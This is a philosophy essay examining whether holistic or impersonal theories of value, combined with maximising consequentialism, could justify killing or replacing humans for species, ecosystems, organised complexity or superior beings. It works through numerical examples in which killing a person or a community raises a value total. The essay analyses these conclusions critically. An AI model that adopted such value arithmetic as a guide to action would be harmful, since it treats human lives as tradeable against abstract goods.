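# Whether impersonal or holistic theories of value can justify sacrificing humans for the wider universe

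## The question and the argument behind it

Moral philosophers disagree about what is worth caring about for its own sake. Many include only human beings and their happiness, freedom and achievements. Others add animals. A smaller group also values things larger than any creature, such as a species, an ecosystem or the universe itself. Some in this group think organised complexity matters most, meaning structure that took a long process to build and is neither simply repetitive nor random, such as that of a rainforest, a symphony or a person.

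These views appeal to people who think the world loses something when a species nobody has ever seen dies out. But if something larger than people has great value, and everyone ought to bring about as much value as possible, then it may sometimes be right to kill people, let them die or replace them. In this debate, "sacrifice" means doing any of these for the sake of a greater value that is not theirs.

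Baum (2016), who accepts the kind of ethics that leads to this worry, raises it in *The Ethics of Outer Space* by imagining that humanity meets an alien civilisation whose members are far more capable of enjoying life than humans are. Humanity could then destroy itself to make room for them. If the aliens care most about flourishing ecosystems, and conclude that humans are better at looking after these, each civilisation would want to destroy itself for the sake of the other, and a race to be first could follow. Baum grants that this may sound absurd, but defends it as "just a particular case of sacrifice for the greater good".

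### What is good and what is right

A theory of value is an account of which things are good and how good they are, while a theory of right action is an account of how one should act. Classical utilitarianism combines the two (happiness is the only good, and one should do whatever produces the most of it), which is perhaps why people so easily confuse them.

The central idea about value is intrinsic value, which a thing has for its own sake rather than for what it leads to. In Baum's example, if health has intrinsic value, then medicine has value only as a means to health. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) surveys what philosophers have proposed as bearers of intrinsic value besides human beings. Some candidates are individual, such as an organism or one creature's wellbeing, and others are wholes, such as species and ecosystems. Holism is the view that wholes have value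 that is not just the sum of their parts' values. Its classic statement is G. E. Moore's doctrine of organic unities. The most sweeping proposals extend intrinsic value to more or less everything, and one of them attributes it to the universe as such, on the ground that the universe is productive, creative and self-realising.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes one state of the world worse than another. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Those who believe in impersonal value think that something can make the world better without being good for anyone. The purest example is the beauty of a planet that no creature will ever visit, but the disagreement also matters when the value in question is somebody's welfare. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that people have a strong moral reason to provide a significantly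 better world for future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, and that one way to do this may be to engineer humanity's extinction and devote the planet's resources to artificial creatures with better lives. If humanity declines, it is hard to see how this could be worse for the artificial creatures, since they never exist. A defender of the person-affecting view can conclude that humanity's refusal has made nothing worse. Someone who counts good lives impersonally will reply that the world is worse without those lives, even if it is worse for nobody.

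The theory of right action that matters most here is consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. "Maximising" refers to this demand for the best. Baum points out that consequentialists usually, though not necessarily, frame their theory as a search for the optimum, and some settle for less. His short defence of the theory shows why anyone who holds it has to consider whether sacrifice could be justified. He argues that, however deplorable torture is, torturing one person might somehow spare many others from torture, so a categorical ban on it would be a mistake, as would a categorical ban on anything else. A consequentialist of this kind therefore does not rule out killing people in advance.

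### The argument in four premises

Put together, these pieces yield the following argument.

1. The universe, or some whole within it, has value that does not depend on being good for people.
2. That value can outweigh the value of human lives.
3. The right act is the one that produces the most value.
4. Situations arise, or could arise, in which sacrificing people produces the most value.

Therefore, in those situations, sacrificing people would be right.

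The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all four premises has to accept the conclusion. Let V(a) be the value of the whole outcome of an act a, including the human lives saved or lost. Premise (3) picks out the act with the highest V. Premise (4) is the claim that, for some set of options, that act sacrifices people. Premise (2) makes this possible, because if human lives had a weight that no amount of any other good could match, no gain to an ecosystem or a galaxy could raise V enough to make up for their loss.

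A maximiser compares all the options, so premise (4) holds only if the sacrifice would do more good than every alternative. These include doing nothing, moving the people elsewhere, paying them to live differently, repairing the damage later, and whatever else the agent could do with the same effort. This makes (4) largely a factual claim, and people who share a theory of value can disagree about it. For example, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a campaign that urges people to stop having children, expects the Earth's biosphere to recover once humans are gone. Baum answers that this view makes sense only for people who place no intrinsic value on the rest of the universe, because extinction would also end the chance of humans carrying flourishing ecosystems to other planets. Baum and the movement could agree that ecosystems are what count and still disagree about extinction.

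A theory of value supplies only premises (1) and (2). It may rank a thriving forest above a village, but nothing follows about what anyone should do to the village until somebody adds a theory of right action. Owe and colleagues list three ways in which philosophers expect agents to respond to intrinsic value. Agents may have to maximise it. They may have to increase it without maximising it, as when a theory asks only for a good enough result or treats the best result as admirable but beyond the call of duty. Or they may have to act always in accordance with certain values, as in deontology, the family of theories built on duties. Someone who thinks that ecosystems have great intrinsic value could accept any of the three without changing her theory of value. If she is a maximiser, she must do whatever makes ecosystems flourish most, even if it sacrifices other goods that the ecosystems outweigh.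 If she thinks she need only do some good, she can restore a wetland and do no more. If she is a deontologist, she might hold that nobody may wantonly wreck an ecosystem or kill an innocent person to save one. The prohibition on killing would then be a side constraint, a limit on how people may be treated that holds even when breaking it would bring about more good.

*Universal Ethics*, a 2019 book chapter by Vidal and Delahaye, is a real example of the gap. It proposes organised complexity as an intrinsic value, measured by logical depth, which is roughly the computing time that the shortest program needs to produce an object. It gives three imperatives: preserve such complexity, augment it, and promote whatever preserves and augments it. Vidal and Delahaye call it possible and perhaps desirable to go further and have utilitarians maximise the growth of complexity instead of happiness, but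 the rest of their proposal does not depend on this step. They also say that killing a human being is a bad action by their standard, since every person is a unique and very complex construct. This judgement about value does not settle whether a bad action can still be right when it prevents something worse.

Premise (3) does not specify what is valuable. A maximiser who thinks that only human lives count would sacrifice them for a forest only if the forest's survival kept more people alive. Nor does a maximiser need holism to reach a similar conclusion. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review, describes an argument that starts from the premise that the moral concern owed to a being is proportional to its capacity for pleasure, pain and similar states. The argument then supposes that many insects have at least one millionth of the average human's capacity. There are about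 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If all of them met that threshold, together they would have at least the moral weight of 10<sup>13</sup> humans, more than a thousand times the present human population, and their welfare might then be humanity's highest ethical priority. All the value in this sum belongs to individual insects, so premise (2) can rest on sheer numbers as well as on the special worth of a whole, and an objection to holism alone does not defeat the argument.

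### Three test cases

Abstract premises are easy to accept when their implications are unclear, so three imaginary cases make those implications concrete. Each is designed so that sacrificing humans seems to produce the most value according to some theory.

In a case called "the cull", a growing settlement is destroying a forest rich in species that live nowhere else, and every peaceful means of stopping the damage has failed. The authorities can save the forest only by killing many of the settlers.

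In the near-copy case, two isolated communities have almost the same language, customs, crafts and knowledge, while a third is unlike any other on Earth. A planner can destroy one of the two similar communities, killing everyone in it, and use its land and wealth to enrich the third.

In the replacement case, humanity gains the power to create beings that are better than humans in every respect that matters morally. Creating them would take everything humans live on, so all humans would die.

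Critics who accuse the land ethic, Aldo Leopold's holistic environmental ethics, of ecofascism have the cull in mind. Ecofascism here means overriding people's fundamental rights for the good of the environment. The near-copy case applies the complexity view to communities of people, using a measure that Vidal and Delahaye illustrate with books. They observe that if one measures the complexity of a library as a whole, two identical books are worth hardly more than one, because the duplicate adds almost no new structure. Measuring the library as a whole is one of five options they describe without choosing among them.

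In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) pose what they call the Difficult Question: should humans take an opportunity to replace themselves with something "in all morally relevant respects, superior", if all humans would die? This wording rules out the objection that the replacements might turn out cold, stupid or miserable, so the only question left is whether their being better is reason enough. Baum and Owe attribute the difficulty to conflicting intuitions. It seems good to improve things where one can, and membership of the human species seems to confer no moral value by itself. But the loss of humanity seems a catastrophe, and it seems unfair to ask people to bring about the deaths of their families, their friends and themselves. They trace the trouble less to humans in particular than to the prospect of losing everything good and familiar at once, so they also pose a variant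 in which something superior replaces all life on Earth.

### Ways of dying, and kinds of verdict

Most moral outlooks distinguish between killing people and letting them die. In the cull, the authorities kill the settlers. If they had instead withheld food during a famine, they would have let the settlers die, which many people regard as a lesser wrong or a different one. For a strict maximiser, this distinction does not matter in itself. The two policies are equally right if their outcomes are equally good, and the maximiser would prefer one only if its outcome were better, for example because it caused less terror or pain.

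Voluntary extinction differs from both. If everyone freely decided to have no children, nobody would die any sooner than otherwise, and humanity would be gone in little more than a century. Here the impersonal view gives the stronger objection, although the person-affecting view usually seems more protective of human beings. On the person-affecting view, this outcome would be worse for few people apart from the last generation, who would grow old with nobody to look after them. On an impersonal view, the absence of the good lives that would have followed is also a loss, possibly an enormous one, and whatever replaced humanity would have to make up for it.

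Consent also matters. *Ethical Values*, which attempts to give moral systems a scientific basis, treats individual sacrifice for the collective good, such as military service or raising children, as essential to social life. But it classes a sacrifice that one party imposes on another as unethical harm. Baum's statement that humanity could destroy itself to make room for happier aliens could describe either a voluntary sacrifice or an imposed one. Eight billion people are unlikely to agree unanimously, so some humans would probably be killing others who wanted to live.

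The word "right" in the conclusion can mean either permitted or required. Under premise (3), if a single act produces the most value, that act is required and every alternative is wrong, including leaving people in peace. A sacrifice is permitted but not required only when it ties with another option for the best result. A theory that asks for enough value, rather than the most, can permit a sacrifice without requiring it. The objection that it is too much to ask people to give up their own lives applies to the requirement, and someone could accept it and still think that volunteers would do nothing wrong. A settler facing the cull objects instead to what the authorities propose to do to her, and her objection would remain even if they were permitted but not required to do it.

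## Value that belongs to wholes

According to premises (1) and (2) of the argument for sacrifice, the universe, or some whole within it, has a value that can outweigh human lives. People may find these premises attractive for different reasons. Some think a thing can be valuable even if nobody will ever enjoy it. Some think wholes, such as species and forests, can have intrinsic value. And some are holists, who think the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts.

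None of these ideas implies the others. A single crystal on a dead moon might be valuable with nobody there to see it, but that would imply nothing about the value of species or forests. Four musicians playing together may be worth more than the same four practising alone, even if all of that value depends on someone hearing the music. A population is a whole, but one can value it just by adding up how well its members' lives go.

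Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of individual welfare. If u<sub>i</sub> is the welfare of person i, the value of an outcome is u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub> + ... + u<sub>n</sub>. *Population Ethics* explains that, on this view, having a happy child is good in itself, apart from anything the child does for others, and that how good it is depends on how far the child's life is above a neutral one. The view is therefore impersonal, since the world is better with the child in it even though she would not have been worse off if she had never existed. But it is not holistic, because a life worth 5 adds 5 regardless of who else is alive. Average utilitarianism instead ranks outcomes by average welfare, so a life's contribution depends on everyone else. For example, a life worth 5 raises the average of a population at 3 but lowers the average of a population at 7. The theory still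 attributes no value to ecosystems or galaxies.

A total utilitarian can favour killing someone only if others, alive now or in the future, gain more welfare than the victim loses, whereas a holist can favour it even if nobody benefits.

### Worlds with nobody in them

The best-known argument for value that nobody enjoys is G. E. Moore's. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had claimed that nothing seems good out of relation to "human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling", and that nobody would think it rational to make nature beautiful if no human being could ever contemplate it. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore replies that he does think it rational. He asks the reader to imagine two worlds. One contains whatever the reader most admires on Earth, such as mountains, rivers and sunsets, in perfect proportion. The other is a heap of filth. No human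 being could ever live in either, so nobody will enjoy the one or hate the other. Moore still thinks it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we should produce it rather than the ugly one if we could.

Sidgwick's claim was universal, so Moore needs only one exception to refute it, however extreme. A sceptic can reply that nobody can judge the case without picturing both worlds, which is already a way of contemplating them, so the reader's preference may just be a reaction to the picture.

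Even if Moore is right about the two worlds, he gives premise (2) almost no support. He grants that any actual choice would affect conscious beings, and that some of these effects should always take priority over mere beauty. In the last chapter, *The Ideal*, he calls the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he later allowed that unseen beauty might have no value at all, and in *Ethics* (1912) he held that every intrinsic good involves consciousness.

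A negligible value can still add up. Suppose an unseen, beautiful planet is worth a billionth of a human life. Baum cites a study implying that the galaxy has billions to tens of billions of potentially habitable planets. If ten billion of them were beautiful, together they would be worth ten lives, and a maximiser would let nine people die to preserve them. To rule this out, Moore would have to say that no quantity of unseen beauty could outweigh a life, which is a much stronger claim than saying that each instance is worth very little.

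In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined a last man, the only survivor of a worldwide collapse, who painlessly destroys every animal and plant he can. He harms no other human, since none are left and none will ever exist again. If only human interests counted, he would be doing nothing wrong, yet to many people what he does seems plainly wrong. Routley concluded that an ethics confined to human interests leaves something out.

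Routley's case is more vivid than Moore's but harder to interpret, because it describes an act rather than comparing two states of the world. Someone who thinks that only experience matters can object to the deaths of the animals, so testing whether unconscious nature has value requires a version in which only plants are left. Even then, part of the unease may be about the man's character, since a person who burns forests for no reason seems callous whether or not the forests are a loss. A deontologist might also say that he violates a duty to respect living things, without claiming that he makes the world worse. And the last man has no fellow humans whose lives he could weigh against the forest, so one can condemn him and still believe that a single child matters more than every tree on Earth.

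Some philosophers extend the question to places with no life. In *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, Rolston (1986) asks whether there is more to say than that Earth is fertile and the rest of the universe is barren. According to Baum, Rolston concludes that humans should preserve "projects of formed integrity, wherever found", which would count against colonising an untouched planet. Baum is more persuaded by Martyn Fogg's reply that humans are part of nature, so there is no clear natural state that they ought to leave alone. Rolston also remarks that a human brain may contain more operational organisation than the whole Andromeda Galaxy, so someone who values that kind of structure has a reason to rank people very high.

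### Whether only experience counts

Baum thinks that only subjective experience has intrinsic value. His argument, which he admits is probably too brief to convince many people, is that only experience feels good. Our good feelings give us a reason to be glad that we exist, and likewise to be glad that other beings with good feelings exist. Ecosystems and lifeless planets may seem nice to us, but they cannot enjoy their own existence, so he concludes that we have no reason to value them for their own sake.

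This explains why good experiences are worth having. To show that nothing else has intrinsic value, Baum must also assume that only things that can enjoy existing have such value. Moore's beautiful world will appeal only to people who already reject this assumption.

Moore also has arguments that do not depend on empty worlds. In *The Ideal* he imagines a person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, none of which is real. He thinks a universe containing only this person would be much worse than one in which the scenery and companions existed, partly because the person's beliefs would be false. Real companions would have experiences of their own, which Baum could count as valuable, so the scenery is a better test. If it is better to admire a real mountain than to have the same experience of an imaginary one, experience cannot be all that matters.

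Moore's other argument is against Sidgwick, who thought that a world without pleasure would have no value and concluded that pleasure must be the only ultimate good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Moore replied that pleasure could be necessary for anything to have value without being the only thing that adds value. Love or the awareness of beauty might be worth nothing without pleasure but still improve a whole that contains it. Someone who accepts this can agree with Baum that a dead universe is worthless and still be a holist about a universe with people in it.

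The experience-only view protects humans less than one might expect. It gives no weight to a forest as such, but it counts the forest's animals, the 10<sup>19</sup> insects and any aliens who are better at enjoying life than humans are. Baum takes the case of the happier aliens seriously because he weighs equal experiences equally, whatever the species.

### The whole and the sum of its parts

Moore's reply to Sidgwick applies his principle of organic unities. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he argues that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion" to the sum of the values of its parts. His example is the consciousness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is conscious of it. Consciousness does not seem to have much value by itself either, since being conscious of something dull may be worth nothing. Yet being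 conscious of something beautiful has great value, more than the value of the object and the value of consciousness added together.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* puts this as a formula. If two things are worth a and b by themselves, and their combination has a further value c, positive or negative, then the whole is worth a + b + c. Moore insisted that a and b stay the same whatever whole the parts belong to, so c belongs to the whole alone. Other philosophers let the parts themselves change in value, so the first might be worth a + c in this whole and a in another. The two methods can always give the same total, but they describe people very differently, as the example of the ten people below will show.

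Moore's view of punishment shows how adding something bad can improve a whole. He thought that vice and pain are each bad, but that the combination is good when a vicious person suffers. Suppose the vice is worth −5, the pain −3 and the combination +4. The total is then −4 with punishment and −5 without it, so punishment improves the whole even though the pain is still bad and even if nobody benefits. This pattern worries critics of holism because the gain lies in how things fit together, while the harm is done to a person.

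Moore did not use the principle to argue for sacrificing people to larger wholes. The most valuable wholes he could think of were personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty, and neither can exist without people. Some philosophers also doubt the principle itself, for example in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*. One way to resist it is to look in each supposed case for an overlooked part whose value would account for the difference between the value of the whole and the sum of the values of its parts.

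Moore had no general theory of which combinations have extra value. Robert Nozick offered one in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), proposing that a thing's intrinsic value is its degree of organic unity, which rises with the diversity of its material and how tightly that material is unified. A blank wall has little organic unity because it lacks diversity, as does a rubbish heap because nothing holds it together. A good painting and a living organism are both diverse and tightly unified. The idea is close to the view that organised complexity is what matters.

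By this standard a person is very valuable, since a mind unites a lifetime of varied experiences. But societies and ecosystems also have some unity, which could increase if a member who fits in badly were gone. Nozick's theory of value does not entail that anyone may remove that member, and he had defended side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

### A group of ten people

Holism and maximising could together require killing someone. Suppose ten people are worth 5 each and their arrangement is worth a further 10, so the total is 50 + 10 = 60. One of them spoils the arrangement, which would be worth 16 without her, making the total 45 + 16 = 61. A maximiser whose only options were to kill her or leave things as they are would have to kill her. A total utilitarian who gave the arrangement no value would count only a fall from 50 to 45.

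On Moore's way of counting, she is worth 5 throughout, and her death destroys all of that value for a gain of 6 that belongs to no individual. If parts can change in value, we could instead say that she is worth 5 − 6 = −1 as part of this whole. The arithmetic is the same, but the second description makes it sound as though nothing of value is lost, which is a good reason to prefer the first.

If she could live equally well elsewhere, and her leaving improved the arrangement just as much, the total would be 50 + 16 = 66, and a maximiser would have to move her rather than kill her.

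The theory of value could be changed in several ways to give a different result. One is to give persons absolute priority, so that the value of the arrangement counts only when two outcomes are equally good for persons. Killing her would then make things worse, however valuable the arrangement became, because the total for persons would fall from 50 to 45. But the slightest gain to one person would justify ruining the most valuable forest or work of art, as long as nobody lost any welfare. Absolute priority also would not rule out sacrificing some people for others. If her death made each of the other nine better off by 1, the total for persons would rise from 50 to 54.

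Another is to put a ceiling on the value of the arrangement. If it can never be worth more than 14, her death can improve it by at most 4, and the total falls to 59. But if the arrangement had started at 0, it could still gain 14, enough to outweigh the deaths of two people. A low ceiling limits how many people a maximiser would sacrifice for an arrangement, but it would have to be no higher than 5 to protect everyone in this example. Anyone who relies on a ceiling therefore has to justify its level.

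A theory can also make the value of the arrangement depend on the people in it. Suppose the arrangement consists entirely of friendships, each worth 0.1. Ten people who are all friends have 45 friendships, worth 4.5 in total. When one of them dies, 36 friendships remain, worth 3.6, so her death reduces both the sum for persons and the value of the arrangement. But this dependence on people does not protect her if relationships can also have negative value. Suppose the other nine, still friends with one another, hate her, and each of these nine hostile relationships is worth −0.7. The arrangement is then worth 3.6 − 6.3 = −2.7, and the total is 47.3. Her death raises the total to 45 + 3.6 = 48.6. To block this result, one would have to say that the end of a bad relationship is an improvement only if the people in it survive, or that other people's hostility cannot count against a person's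 life.

### The value of variety

*The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, sets out an unusually precise holistic theory of value, which he developed with Christian Tarsney. The theory is about welfare and assigns no value to rocks or rivers. It is holistic because how much an experience adds to the value of a world depends on what other experiences that world contains.

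It starts by comparing two futures with equally large populations. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks that Variety is better, but two principles shared by most theories of population ethics imply the opposite. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person is an improvement, because it is better for some and worse for nobody (the Pareto principle). The result has the same number of people at the same level as Homogeneity, so if only welfare levels matter, and not who has them (Anonymity), the two are equally good. Homogeneity must then be better than the original Variety.

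To avoid this, the Saturation View arranges all possible types of experience in a landscape, with similar types close together. Each good experience adds intensity at its own place and nearby, in proportion to its welfare. The more intensity a region already has, the less value further intensity adds, and the region's value approaches but never reaches a limit. The value of a world is the total across the landscape, minus a similar total for bad experiences. MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel under an array of small lights, where Homogeneity makes one patch extremely bright and Variety lights up the whole wheel.

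In the simplified version of the theory, a region with welfare intensity x is worth x/(x + 1). Doubling the intensity in one region from 3 to 6 raises its value only from 0.75 to about 0.86, while two separate regions with an intensity of 3 each are worth 1.5 together.

In the near-copy case, this formula can favour the planner. Suppose the two similar communities each contribute an intensity of 3 to one region, and the third contributes 1 to another. The total value is about 0.86 + 0.5 = 1.36. If the planner destroys one of the similar communities and the third doubles its intensity to 2, the total is about 0.75 + 0.67 = 1.42. The world is better on this measure, although the sum of welfare has fallen from 7 to 5.

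MacAskill would not accept these numbers for real communities. His preferred version adds what he calls soft saturation, where extra welfare counts almost in full until there are enormous numbers of very similar experiences. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, he stresses that an exact copy of a good life adds almost as much value as the original. On Earth, the view would therefore give nearly the same verdicts as total utilitarianism, and the planner would destroy about three times as much value as she created. Her plan would add value overall only in a future with astronomical numbers of near-copies. This protects the people in the near-copy case, but their protection depends on how many others resemble them.

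In the same replies, he answers Elliott Thornley's objection that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and no one's better. MacAskill replies that the superiority of Variety was always a claim about the pattern of value in the world, and that anyone who insists on the Pareto principle must also deny that art or the natural environment has value apart from welfare. He adds that people would choose a varied life over endless repetition of their single best moment, and that, "morally speaking, we are all living one life". But a person who repeats her best moment less often is compensated by the rest of her own life, whereas the people made worse off by the move to Variety get nothing in return.

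The total value of a world is bounded on this view. Each region can have only so much value, and the landscape as a whole is finite in the relevant sense, so the limits of all the regions add up to a finite number. MacAskill counts this as an advantage, partly because a bounded theory avoids fanaticism. A reader of the shorter version, Forethought's *The Saturation View*, objects that the ceiling is unmotivated, and suspects that it comes from how we perceive value rather than from value itself. A logarithm also gives diminishing returns, but it grows without limit. With a logarithm, a large enough number of barely good lives could again be better than a utopia, though it would take many more of them.

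The objection is at least partly right. Even if each extra copy is worth less than the last, the total value of the copies may have no limit. The draft supports a limit on each region with a further judgement, that no number of copies of one good experience could be better than a sufficiently rich and varied world. It supports the finite landscape by saying that there is only so much worth exploring, and it allows that one could instead defend the whole structure by its attractive results. Defending a theory by its results is respectable in ethics, but it will not persuade anyone who would welcome another happy person however many similar people there are.

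The Saturation View applies its ceiling to everyone's welfare, whereas the ceiling in the example of the ten people applied only to their arrangement and left the people's own value intact. In a world close to the limit, losing a great many good lives would therefore barely change the total. The badness of suffering can saturate too. MacAskill acknowledges that if there is already enough suffering, adding any amount of similar suffering along with one barely good life can be better than doing nothing. He calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. Setting the limit on badness astronomically high would make such situations extremely rare but not impossible.

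## Organised complexity as the thing to maximise

On the Saturation View, variety has value only in experiences, so a library that nobody will ever read adds nothing to the world's value. Vidal and Delahaye think such a library can be valuable in itself. They want an ethics that any being capable of valuing things, including robots and extraterrestrials, could adopt and use to assign a value to any physical object. They argue that a purely human-centred ethics could not settle whether it would be bad to destroy a newly found planet full of life. An ethics of human happiness also cannot easily explain why a symphony has value in itself. They propose that living planets, symphonies and people are all valuable because they have organised complexity.

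Their measure of organised complexity comes from Charles Bennett, who studies the physics of computation at IBM. In *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) himself asked whether the theory of computation could yield a criterion of ethical or cultural value that does not put humans at the centre. For a maximiser who accepted such a criterion, the case for sacrificing people would depend on how much organised complexity their deaths would destroy and how much more they would make possible.

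### Energy, information and organisation

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson defines complexity as the rate at which energy flows through a system, divided by the system's mass. Vidal and Delahaye object that no energy flows through a painting, so by this definition a painting has no complexity, and no value either if complexity is the guide to value. The definition also fails to reflect the progress of computers. From the 1960s on, the number of computations a computer could do with a unit of energy doubled about every year and a half, so the same flow of energy could support far more complicated work. A related measure, "emergy", counts the solar energy that went into making a thing. But an ingot of aluminium takes a great deal of energy to produce and is not particularly complex.

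Information looks more promising, but in *Organized Complexity* (2016), a companion paper, Delahaye and Vidal call it an error to think that Kolmogorov complexity measures the value of information. We can describe any digital object as a string of 0s and 1s, and its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string. A million zeros have very little, because a program can just say "print 0 a million times". A million coin tosses almost certainly have no pattern, so the shortest program must contain nearly the whole string. Random strings therefore score highest, and someone who maximised Kolmogorov complexity would prefer a disk full of random noise to the same disk full of Bach.

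Luciano Floridi's information ethics is an older attempt to give moral standing to everything that consists of information. Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, a preprint without peer review, lists its four principles. Agents ought not to cause entropy in the "infosphere", and they ought to prevent it, remove it, and promote the flourishing of informational entities and of the infosphere as a whole. Zenil objects that a thing's entropy depends on which of its features one measures, and that low entropy can be trivial, as it is on a blank disk. Floridi means "metaphysical entropy", however, so an objection to statistical entropy may not apply to his view. The principles also leave open whether agents may sacrifice some entities when the infosphere as a whole would flourish more without them.

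### Logical depth

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of x*, the shortest program that outputs x. The logical depth of x, written LD(x), is to a first approximation the computing time x* needs to produce x.

A million zeros are shallow, because a tiny program prints them almost at once. A million coin tosses are shallow too, since the shortest program contains the string and only copies it out. The first million digits of pi look as patternless as coin tosses, but a short program can calculate them, and calculating takes longer than copying. Vidal and Delahaye therefore count them as deep, along with the list of prime numbers and a piece of music translated into 0s and 1s.

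Bennett treats the shortest program as the most plausible explanation of an object, so the program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes his description of a deep structure as "superficially random but subtly redundant". Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* gives the example of a fossil, which is deep because it is hard to explain without a long evolution. Age alone does not make an object deep. An old rock may contain evidence of when it solidified, but so little has happened to it since that a computer could simulate its history quickly.

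The simple definition is fragile, because a program only slightly longer than the shortest might run much faster. Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) therefore gives a definition with two parameters. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. Anyone who believed the object had a quicker history would have to accept those s bits as ad hoc assumptions. If s is 20, that is roughly like believing that a fair coin came up tails twenty times in a row, which has about one chance in a million.

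Bennett uses this definition to prove a "slow growth law", under which a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that involves chance can do so only with low probability. His example is a flask of sterile nutrient. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the nutrient to turn into a bacterial culture, but the nutrient does not do so by itself. If somebody adds a single bacterium, bacteria soon fill the flask. On Bennett's account, nearly all the organised complexity arrived with the first bacterium, and its many descendants add little. Vidal and Delahaye remark that the slow growth law would have given scientists a reason to reject spontaneous generation in advance, since complex living things could hardly appear within a few days.

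So depth is slow to create but quick to copy, and a theory that values it gives strong reasons to protect the last example of anything. It gives much weaker reasons to protect a duplicate, because almost everything in it would still exist elsewhere if it were destroyed. The law also limits what anyone can gain by destruction. A planner who seizes a community's wealth cannot use it to quickly make another community much deeper, unless she copies the depth from elsewhere.

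### Preserve, augment, promote

Vidal and Delahaye give three imperatives, the first of which is to preserve organised complexity, because it took time and effort to appear. They suggest making more effort to preserve things that have fewer copies, since destroying one of a hundred copies of a book is less grave than destroying the last. Sometimes preserving a thing's function may be enough. For example, we don't miss vacuum-tube computers, because newer machines do everything they did.

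The next imperative is to augment complexity, which takes patience because of the slow growth law. The last is to "recursively promote" whatever preserves and augments complexity. A mathematician who proves a theorem works at level 0. Publishing the theorem in a book is level 1, because it lowers the risk of losing the result. Funding a library that keeps the book is level 2, and helping a government that collects taxes to build libraries is level 3. A library's security system is valuable because of what it protects, even though it is not very complex itself.

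Taken alone, the duty to preserve would count against killing anyone. But Vidal and Delahaye say that preserving may sometimes matter less than augmenting or promoting, and they give no rule for weighing the three. The point about function is also more troubling when applied to people, because if a better telescope makes the loss of Galileo's design tolerable, somebody could say the same about a doctor who is replaced by a better one. Vidal and Delahaye do not say this, but their three imperatives do not rule it out.

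### The planner's arithmetic

To say what augmenting complexity means, one has to decide how the complexity of different things adds up. Vidal and Delahaye divide the world into components C<sub>1</sub>, C<sub>2</sub>, ..., C<sub>n</sub>, which might be people, countries or galaxies, and describe five quantities that one could maximise:

- **Global:** LD(C<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub> + ... + C<sub>n</sub>), the depth of everything taken together.
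- **Additive:** LD(C<sub>1</sub>) + LD(C<sub>2</sub>) + ... + LD(C<sub>n</sub>), the sum of the separate depths.
- **Egalitarian:** the depth of the least deep component.
- **Elitist:** the depth of the deepest component.
- **Product:** LD(C<sub>1</sub>) × LD(C<sub>2</sub>) × ... × LD(C<sub>n</sub>), which they call "Nashian".

They think each has arguments in its favour, and add, fairly, that someone who values happiness has to make the same choice.

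In the near-copy case, suppose the two similar communities are exact duplicates with a depth of 10 each, and the third has a depth of 50. The planner can destroy one duplicate to raise the third community's depth to 55 in one version of the case, or to 65 in another. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the depth of a community.

| Quantity | Before | After, third community at 55 | After, third community at 65 |
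|---|---|---|---|
| Global | about 60 | about 65 | about 75 |
| Additive | 70 | 65 | 75 |
| Egalitarian | 10 | 10, or 0 | 10, or 0 |
| Elitist | 50 | 55 | 65 |
| Product | 5,000 | 550, or 0 | 650, or 0 |

The global total rises in both versions. The duplicates together are worth about 10, so losing one barely lowers the total, and any real gain to the third community is enough to justify killing everyone in one duplicate. On the elitist view, the killing would also be justified, even if the two smaller communities had nothing in common, because only the deepest component counts.

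On the additive view, the plan is unjustified if the third community reaches only 55, because the planner destroys 10 to gain 5. If it reaches 65, the plan is justified, because she destroys 10 to gain 15. The duplicates therefore count for 10 on the additive view but for almost nothing on the global view.

The egalitarian result depends on whether the destroyed community still counts, with a depth of zero. If it does, the minimum falls from 10 to 0 and the plan is wrong. If it drops out, the minimum stays at 10 and the plan is permitted. But the planner could then also raise the minimum from 10 to at least 50 by destroying both duplicates, which is an ugly result. If instead every community that has ever died out counts as zero, the minimum is already zero and nothing she does can lower it. An egalitarian would therefore have to count only the communities that exist when the planner makes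 her choice, including any she goes on to destroy.

If the destroyed community counts as zero, the product is zero and the plan is wrong. If the community is left out of the product, the result depends on the units used to measure depth. In the original units, the product falls from 5,000 to 550. In units ten times as large, it rises from 5 (1 × 1 × 5) to 5.5 (1 × 5.5), so the same plan looks like an improvement. A product of three numbers is not comparable with a product of two, so this version of the rule gives the planner no useful guidance.

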